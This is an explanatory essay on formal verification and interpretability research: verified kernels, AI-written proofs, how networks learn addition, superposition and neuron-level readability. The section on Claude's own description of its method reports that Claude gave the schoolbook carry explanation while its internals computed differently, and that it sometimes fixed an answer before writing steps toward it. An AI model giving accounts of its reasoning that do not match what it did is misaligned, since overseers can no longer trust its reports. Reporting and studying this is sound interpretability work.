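Formal verification is a way to be certain about some of a program's behavior. People write an exact specification of what the program should do, then prove that the program meets it. A proof checker examines every step of the proof.

This used to take a lot of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the central program that controls what other programs can do). Its original verification in 2009 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof (*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). The kernel has 8,700 lines of code, so each line needed about 23 lines of proof (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025). Researchers are still extending the work, and in August 2026 the company Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof that seL4 stops programs from learning information without permission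 on one widely used family of processors.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and took only a few weeks. Proofs about compiled code do not depend on the compiler being free of bugs, as Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) explains about a similar project.

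A few weeks and 20 person-years are not directly comparable, because the two projects proved different kinds of things. The seL4 proofs cover what the kernel is supposed to do. Claude's proofs establish that 239 test programs built from the libraries do not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the libraries may still have other bugs. The proofs also assume a particular model of the processor and operating system.

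A proof covers only what its specification and model include. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing these has become the hardest part of verification now that AI can do much of the proving. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a tester ran a verified program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find two bugs in places the proofs did not cover.

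A proof can also be correct without giving anyone an explanation. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the AI can try again. People can therefore trust a proof without reading it. Reading Claude's 180 million lines at one line per second would take almost six years. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, and Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, notes that it was certified correct before any person understood how it works. Someone could likewise prove that a network never does a certain dangerous thing without knowing what algorithm the network uses.

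### What the comparison means for the three views

In Olah's comparison, Guest and colleagues are right that people understand the processor, since people know the network's architecture and every operation it can perform. But someone could know everything about the 6502 chip without knowing how *Pitfall* works. The game calculates each of its 255 jungle screens from the one before by shifting the bits of a single byte, so it stores no map of them. That procedure is in the program, not in the chip's design. In memory, the program looks like any other list of numbers, where 105 can be an instruction or the letter "i", so people cannot tell from a file's format that it contains only data.

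People who think the arithmetic leaves out the learned algorithm can cite the 6502 experiment as strong evidence that a complete low-level description can fail to explain a system. But the experiment doesn't show that networks contain anything like the chip's adder, which engineers designed into it.

The failure of existing methods does not show that networks lack short explanations, because those methods also failed on a chip that students learn to explain in an introductory course. A better reason to doubt that networks have short explanations is that nobody designed them to be explained. An explanation can also be useful without being short or complete. Programmers use the source code of CPython, a large program, to find and fix particular faults, even though no one can foresee everything it will do.

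## Whether a learned algorithm can be recovered: the case of addition

Addition is a good test of whether researchers can recover the algorithm a network has learned, because the right answers are known but there are many ways to reach them. For example, a person can add two numbers by carrying digits, by laying two rulers end to end and measuring the total length, or by looking up the sum in a table.

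### Adding numbers by turning a clock hand

In one well-known case, researchers recovered the algorithm a network had learned for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In addition modulo 12, the numbers run from 0 to 11 and then start again, so 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113. The network has four attention heads, one layer of 512 neurons and more than 200,000 parameters. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6.

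The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these training pairs right but did worse than random guessing on the rest, so it had memorized its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, which meant it now had a method that worked on new pairs. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

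Nanda and colleagues found that this method treats numbers as angles. It has three steps, which also work for 9 + 5 modulo 12.

The network starts by looking up an angle for each number. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. A table with one row per number is enough for this, so the network doesn't need a general way to calculate sines.

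The next step adds the angles. If w is the angle for one hour, two standard identities from trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the total:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For 9 and 5, the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. The two angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so the method needs no separate step for subtracting 12.

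Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input, so the network can store them as parameters and only has to calculate a weighted sum. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero and its cosine is 1. On the clock face, 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 both score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

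With 113 positions on the circle, the neighbors of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer itself. The network therefore uses five values of w and adds up the scores. In one step, the five angles advance by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. The right answer scores 1 for every value of w, but a wrong answer that scores well for one usually scores badly for another. The same method works on a clock with an extra hand that moves 150° per hour. For that hand, 1 and 3 score −0.87, which cancels their 0.87 from the first hand. The right answer has a total of 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 0 and 4, have a total of 1.

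### How Nanda and colleagues found and tested the algorithm

Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that it took a week and a half of studying the weights to work out what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine the account. The algorithm seemed obvious only afterward. In a later talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda said it fits on one slide.

An early clue was in the table where the network looks up its numbers. The Fourier transform splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. In this table, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network used five of them. In a table of random numbers, all the frequencies would have similar strength.

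A pattern like this could still be a side effect, so Nanda and colleagues changed the network in ways that would have predictable results if their account was right.

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations of 433 neurons with values from trigonometric formulas | Loss rises by 3%, and accuracy stays the same |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that represent the angle of a + b | Loss falls by 77% |
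| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | Loss rises considerably |
| Remove all the other frequencies from the scores | Loss falls by 70% |
| Remove the cosines and sines of all five frequencies from the neurons' output | Loss rises to 5.27 |

The last result is the most convincing, because without the angles the network does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. The improvements of 77% and 70% are small in absolute terms, since the loss was already below 0.000001, but they suggest that the parts outside the algorithm contributed only noise.

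Nanda and colleagues also used this account to study training, by measuring how much the network depended on the five frequencies at each stage. This dependence began to grow after about 1,400 passes through the examples, roughly 8,000 passes before accuracy on new pairs suddenly improved. The network had been building the general method while still using the memorized answers, although its outputs did not show this. Accuracy jumped when training removed what was left of the memorized answers.

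Some details remained unexplained. Formulas with a single frequency did not fit the other 79 neurons well. The hardest part of the algorithm is multiplying the cosine for a by the cosine for b, and Nanda and colleagues found the products in the neurons' activations but did not isolate the steps that produce them. Researchers have also disputed whether all networks trained on this task use the same algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the different versions follow one general plan.

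### Rules of thumb in language models

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, with the same parameters it uses for everything else, so its method may be much less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four openly available models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The test problems were ones such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token. The model therefore has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass, without writing down any steps.

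To find which parts of a model matter for arithmetic, researchers ran it on one problem, replaced the activations of one part with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the output changed. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to do this well.

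Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the activation of each of these 3,200 neurons for different pairs of numbers. They matched 91% of them to simple rules. One neuron, for example, activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons activate when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a particular number.

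None of these rules gives the answer alone, but together they can single it out. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and one neuron favors answers from 150 to 180, another favors answers from 140 to 165, and a third favors answers that end in 8. Only 158, the right answer, fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

They tested it by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, average accuracy fell from 95% to 66%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules.

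The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although the researchers had thought it might make mistakes where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less in total. The rules are therefore better at explaining how the model usually gets its answers than at predicting which problems it will get wrong.

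Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. By "algorithm" they mean a general method such as carrying digits. If the word covers any procedure stated in terms of what the numbers stand for, a collection of rules is also a learned algorithm, though a longer and less reliable one. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, and that models that split numbers into single digits may work differently.

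### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first looked at how language models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as Nikankin and colleagues had, and a slightly newer version of Llama than theirs. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right, and GPT-J got 80.5%.

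Kantamneni and Tegmark found that nine values describe most of the information about a number that the models use when adding. One value grows linearly with the number. The others are the cosines and sines of four angles, which complete a full turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The angle that repeats every 10 numbers is the same for 7, 37 and 47, so it represents the last digit. The angle that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even. A helix is a curve that rises steadily while going around a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also use the word for this version with four circles.

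"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a problem with the wrong first number, then inserting activations for the right one. The model's own activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. The nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with nine values and 3.09 for one based on powers of the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not work, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

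They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. This resembles the small network's method, but also uses a rough measure of size.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the most important step, the calculation by which layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one. They suspect that these layers use the same trigonometric identities as the small network. The helix also captured less than the statistical summary did on three of five other tasks, including dividing by 5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method may be only one of several that the models combine.

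### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

They began by building a "replacement model". A neuron in Claude often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second model, related to a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of Claude's neurons using 30 million features. Only about 235 are active for an average token. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and how much each one raises or lowers the others and the final answer. They removed the less important features and grouped similar ones by hand.

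The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths, which run side by side:

- **Rough size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. Claude has in effect memorized the table of one-digit sums, as many people have, but it estimates the total instead of carrying a 1 as a schoolchild would.

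Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs a separate feature for "6 plus 9". Suppose a feature had to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5, using only a weighted sum of features for the individual numbers. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. These two problems contain the same four numbers as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the weighted sums for the first two problems have the same total as those for the other two. If the first two are both above zero, at least one of the others must be as well, and the feature will wrongly activate for a sum of 4 or 6. The same kind of limit stops a single unit from computing exclusive-or, and an extra step solves it.

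The researchers checked the graph by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, which kept the rough size of the original answer but had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The researchers could use the graph to predict which path would change, but not always the exact answer.

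The "6 plus 9" feature also activates in texts that contain no explicit addition. One such text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the year's last digit comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has a general role in addition and is not just part of a memorized answer to 36 + 59.

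Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules as Nikankin and colleagues, and showed how simple ones combine into more precise ones. They consider the helix a complementary description, since a feature for sums ending in 5 could get its information from the angle that repeats every 10 numbers. But some of the features they found, such as those for numbers that begin with a certain digit, do not fit the helix.

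### Claude's own description of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had reached 95. Claude described the method schools teach, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the attribution graph for that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, including those for rough size.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. It learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until the answers were right, and this process did not require its method to match its explanation. Someone checking the explanation would not notice the mismatch, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to get 95.

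People therefore cannot recover a model's algorithm just by asking for it. The steps a model writes before its answer can affect the result, but they are not always reliable either. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the two studies, describes a math problem in which Claude settled on the answer before producing steps that led to it.

### What attribution graphs leave out

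Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

The replacement model is an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues built a similar one for a small 18-layer model. The replacement predicted the same next token as the small model only half the time on varied prompts that the small model got right without being very confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. In one example, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost everything in the graph for the disguised words was a correction term, so the researchers could not trace how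 Claude had recognized the request.

The graphs also take Claude's attention as given. They show what information attention moves from one token to another, but not why. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention selected that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Addition suits the method well because attention mostly copies the two numbers.

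A graph also normally shows only active features, even though a model's answer may depend on a feature that something else has switched off. And a replacement model can give the right output by a different route from the original. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on Claude. The replacement predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but much less well after many layers.

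### Longer sums and newer models

These studies of language models used small numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested how well leading commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, could add two numbers of up to 100 digits when told to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini that could run code. Most of the models made some mistakes even with 20-digit numbers. A program that carries digits correctly works at any length, so these models did not reliably carry out the schoolbook method, regardless of how they may describe what they did. The accuracy figures do not show what method they used instead.

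*The Shape of Addition* (2026) and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) study geometric structures in how language models do arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the neurons that act as rules of thumb also work when a problem is written in words or computer code. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) studies a representation of numbers shared by different operations and kinds of input. There is still no complete account of how any large model does arithmetic, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding as an open problem.

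### Addition and the three views

Nanda and colleagues knew their network's design, its purpose and the exact function it had to compute, but still needed weeks to find its method. The design and the training examples also stayed the same when the network suddenly improved, going from memorized answers to a general method. People who say that neural networks are already understood would have predicted little of this.

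Guest and colleagues' claim that networks contain only data fits the small network poorly, because that network correctly adds thousands of pairs of numbers it was not trained on. The claim better fits Claude, whose features for pairs of digits amount to a stored table. But Claude combines the table with an estimate of the sum's size and also uses it to predict dates, so a list of what it has stored would not explain how it gets its answers.

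The small network also shows that a trained network can have a short explanation. The language models are harder to explain. Although addition has a short method, Llama 3 relies on thousands of neurons that each contribute a little. Wolfram's rule arrays were also needlessly complicated, but Nikankin and colleagues, unlike Wolfram, could say what most of the important parts respond to.

The results therefore support the view that the networks learn an algorithm, but researchers have come close to recovering a complete one only for a small network with a single task. In the language models, they have identified many of the parts and the order in which those parts work. They have also predicted the effects of some changes, with errors such as the 91 that should have been 92.

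Addition was also easier to study than most tasks because mathematicians had worked out the theory of waves and circles long before, so Nanda could recognize cosines in the weights. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is difficult even for some other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not every operation has a known algorithm of this kind. A network that solved such a task might use an unknown method, and researchers could overlook it.

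Addition also makes it unusually easy to check what a feature does, because researchers can plot the feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues needed these plots because, from examples of ordinary text alone, they had mistakenly concluded that the feature for "6 plus 9" detects any sum ending in 5. They expect to make worse mistakes with features that affect whether Claude refuses a request, because there is no complete list of requests to plot.

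## Whether the parts of a network have readable meanings

A programmer can start reading unfamiliar source code from its variables and functions, because someone gave each of them a job and a name. A trained network has no such names, and it may have no parts with jobs clear enough to name. Nikankin and colleagues matched most of the neurons that Llama 3 uses for arithmetic to simple rules. But Anthropic considered single neurons too hard to interpret, so before studying addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features from a second model. Much of the field made the same choice, until several studies in 2026 questioned whether single neurons are too hard to interpret.

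### Reading activations along different directions

Researchers can divide a list of activations into parts in more than one way. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, a researcher can record those two numbers, or their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Each pair determines the other, so no information is lost. On a graph with one axis per neuron, the sum and difference are readings along two diagonal directions. A basis is a set of directions for reading activations. In the neuron basis, each direction corresponds to one neuron.

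If every layer were linear, no basis would be better than another. An engineer could rotate the activations with a matrix R and build the opposite rotation, R⁻¹, into the next layer:

(W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁x) = W₂W₁x.

The copy would give the same output as the original network for every input, but its individual activations would all be different. A label such as "this unit detects cats" could be true of the original and false of the copy.

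ReLU removes most of this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the engineer first rotates (1, −1) by a quarter turn, the result is (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed what the layer computes. Researchers therefore call the neuron basis "privileged", meaning that the network's design makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. Training can still spread a feature over many neurons if that reduces the loss.

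The residual stream is the running list of activations to which each stage of a language model adds its output. In microgpt it has 16 numbers. No function like ReLU acts on these numbers one at a time, so in theory no position should be special. In 2023, however, Anthropic researchers found that some positions are special in practice. In the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, they provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common method for adjusting parameters during training, which scales the adjustments for each position separately.

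### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

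The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to work out fully how these neurons arise.

A small example shows how two neurons can store three features, if their activations can be negative. Each feature has a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

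- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87).

When a feature is active, the network adds that feature's direction to the two activations. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. If only feature 1 is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU turns these into (1, 0, 0), which are the correct values for the three features.

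If features 1 and 2 are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1). ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which shows the right two features but at half strength. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and all the readings are 0.

Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases in which any is active. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together on half of all inputs, and the resulting errors may outweigh the benefit of storing an extra feature. Storing one feature per neuron would avoid these errors but leave no room for the third feature.

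Neither neuron in this example has a single meaning. The second neuron's activation is 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3, even if the two features are unrelated. The readings would stay the same if all three directions turned by the same angle, so the way features share neurons is arbitrary. This part of the theory was discouraging because it meant that studying a neuron's responses would reveal little about how the network works.

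Larger networks have much more room for concepts, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. *The Story So Far*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simpler picture in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Under that scheme, 1,000 neurons would provide 499,500 pairs.

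Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one possible cause. Suppose a network represents dogs as (1, 1) and cars as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, but this is not superposition, because the network stores only two features in two neurons. A change of basis separates them. Adding the two activations gives 2 for a dog and 0 for a car, and subtracting the second from the first gives 0 for a dog and 2 for a car.

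### What sparse autoencoders do

If features overlap, researchers have to find their directions before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this automatically. It takes a list of activations x and calculates a much longer list of feature activations f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b).

A second matrix, W₂, then produces an approximate copy of x from f. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b to make the copy accurate while keeping most entries of f at zero. Trained on many examples from the two neurons above, a sparse autoencoder with three features should learn the three directions. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

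In 2023, Anthropic extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. In May 2024, it did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and some of those features seemed relevant to safety.

The copies were poor, however. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (July 2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's copy usually made a language model only as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, which could make the predictions even worse.

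Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a misleading scale. Raising the loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, because the same reduction in loss takes far more computing power when the loss is already low. Leo Gao basically agreed, but wanted researchers to judge autoencoders by how well people can explain their features, not just by the quality of the copy. Nanda also agreed, though he thought that converting the damage into computing power was difficult and that autoencoders could still be useful.

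Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list further problems. The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to copy has no interpretation. A feature may split into several narrower ones. A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one, so that, for example, a feature for words beginning with "s" is not active for "snake". Researchers also have to train new autoencoders to study how a network changes during training.

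A sparse autoencoder also assumes that each feature is a single number along a single direction. This assumption fits poorly with the small network that adds on a clock face, which needs two numbers, a cosine and a sine, for each angle. An autoencoder could break one circle into many separate features, such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 7". Each feature would be easy to name, but a list of them would not show that they lie on a circle.

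### Finding circuits in the neuron basis

Arora and colleagues tested whether researchers needed autoencoders to find circuits. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a simple task, subject-verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In harder versions, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" and not "has".

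For each version of the task, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the choice of verb. They kept the neurons that contributed most and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then checked on 40 new pairs whether the model still favored the right verb as strongly as before. They also fixed only the chosen neurons to see whether this effect disappeared.

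About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 gave almost perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of neurons were as small and accurate as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons had favored autoencoders partly because researchers measured neurons in the wrong place. They used a layer's outputs, which have no privileged basis, after a matrix had mixed the neurons' activations together. Using the activations before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. It treats each nonlinear function as a multiplication, using the value the function had for that input, which makes effects easier to trace back through many layers. Arora and colleagues used this approximation only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

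They also repeated a case from Anthropic's study of Claude, in which a model has to name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the answer. So a circuit of neurons can describe some reasoning as well as grammar.

A small circuit isn't necessarily readable. These tests show that a few neurons can control a choice of verb, but not what each neuron responds to.

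### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

On October 15, 2026, Cammarata published an essay arguing that people can read most neurons directly. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped make the case for superposition in 2020.

In his essay, Nick Cammarata says that the cat-and-car neuron detects only V shapes. The technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats. Round shapes, such as balls and wheels, push its activation in the opposite direction.

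According to 高, Cammarata blames the original mistake partly on a tool that created pictures by adjusting pixels to raise a neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the pictures even when the neuron was responding to something else. The newer version of the tool makes pictures that activate the network more like real photographs do. The researchers also looked at what lowers each neuron's activation.

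Another famous example appeared to show InceptionV1 storing information about cars in a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata's team now thinks these neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which can include both dogs and cars. Cammarata says that this was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah ever found, and that he knows of no one who has published another.

These findings support Hill's warning that people should not expect a network to use familiar categories. Researchers had looked for things with everyday names, such as cats and cars, and called the neuron incoherent when it did not fit. The V-shape explanation can also be tested. If it is right, the neuron should respond to V shapes unlike anything in the training photographs, but not to a cat photographed so that its head looks round.

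Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to two unrelated things.

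This idea is risky because a person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. 高 illustrates this with a chain from yellow flowers through dogs in flower fields to broccoli. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, such an explanation could be too easy to vary. Researchers can test it by examining copies of the network saved during training. If the explanation is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to the full phrase.

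Cammarata's team also shrank a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. According to 高, the 10 neurons were still readable but had broader functions, rather than mixing unrelated things. One of them combined curve detectors for ten different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it may seem, because superposition works best for features that are rarely active, and curves are common in photographs. A fairer test would shrink a layer that stores thousands of rare and unrelated facts.

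### How many neurons have one job

The second step of the argument depends on how neurons work in Qwen3-32B. Each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a smooth function similar to ReLU to one, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be positive or negative. Cammarata calls these two sides the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits preliminary and says the exact figures depend on what people count as "one thing" and how far they look into weak activations. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to hats with his campaign slogan and to people connected with him.

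Goodfire's next study relied less on judgments of this kind. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to experiment on neurons and describe them in ordinary language. They then tested whether another model could predict a neuron's behavior from its description alone. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts.

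| Test of a neuron's description | Result |
|---|---|
| Distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and put them back into the network after removing the neuron | Repairs 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | Activation higher than anywhere in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

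The first test is fairly easy. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "American states" could pick out most passages that activate a neuron for Colorado. The other two are harder because the description must be precise enough to predict how strongly the neuron activates or to create new examples.

Weak activations are harder to describe than strong ones, but Tigges and colleagues found that they also matter less. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

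Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the Gospel writer. In both cases, the neuron contributes the name "John" to the output. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

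Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, so researchers rarely have to separate two contributions in the same place. The share of neurons that contribute more than one concept could still be higher than 1%, because a neuron could contribute one concept in some texts and a different one in others. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them.

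Facts were spread across more neurons. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be readable even if no single neuron stores it.

A neuron's label can be useful even when nobody knows how the rest of the network works. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behavior worked about as well as methods that require training. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that further training had added to a model.

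### The dispute over the neuron findings

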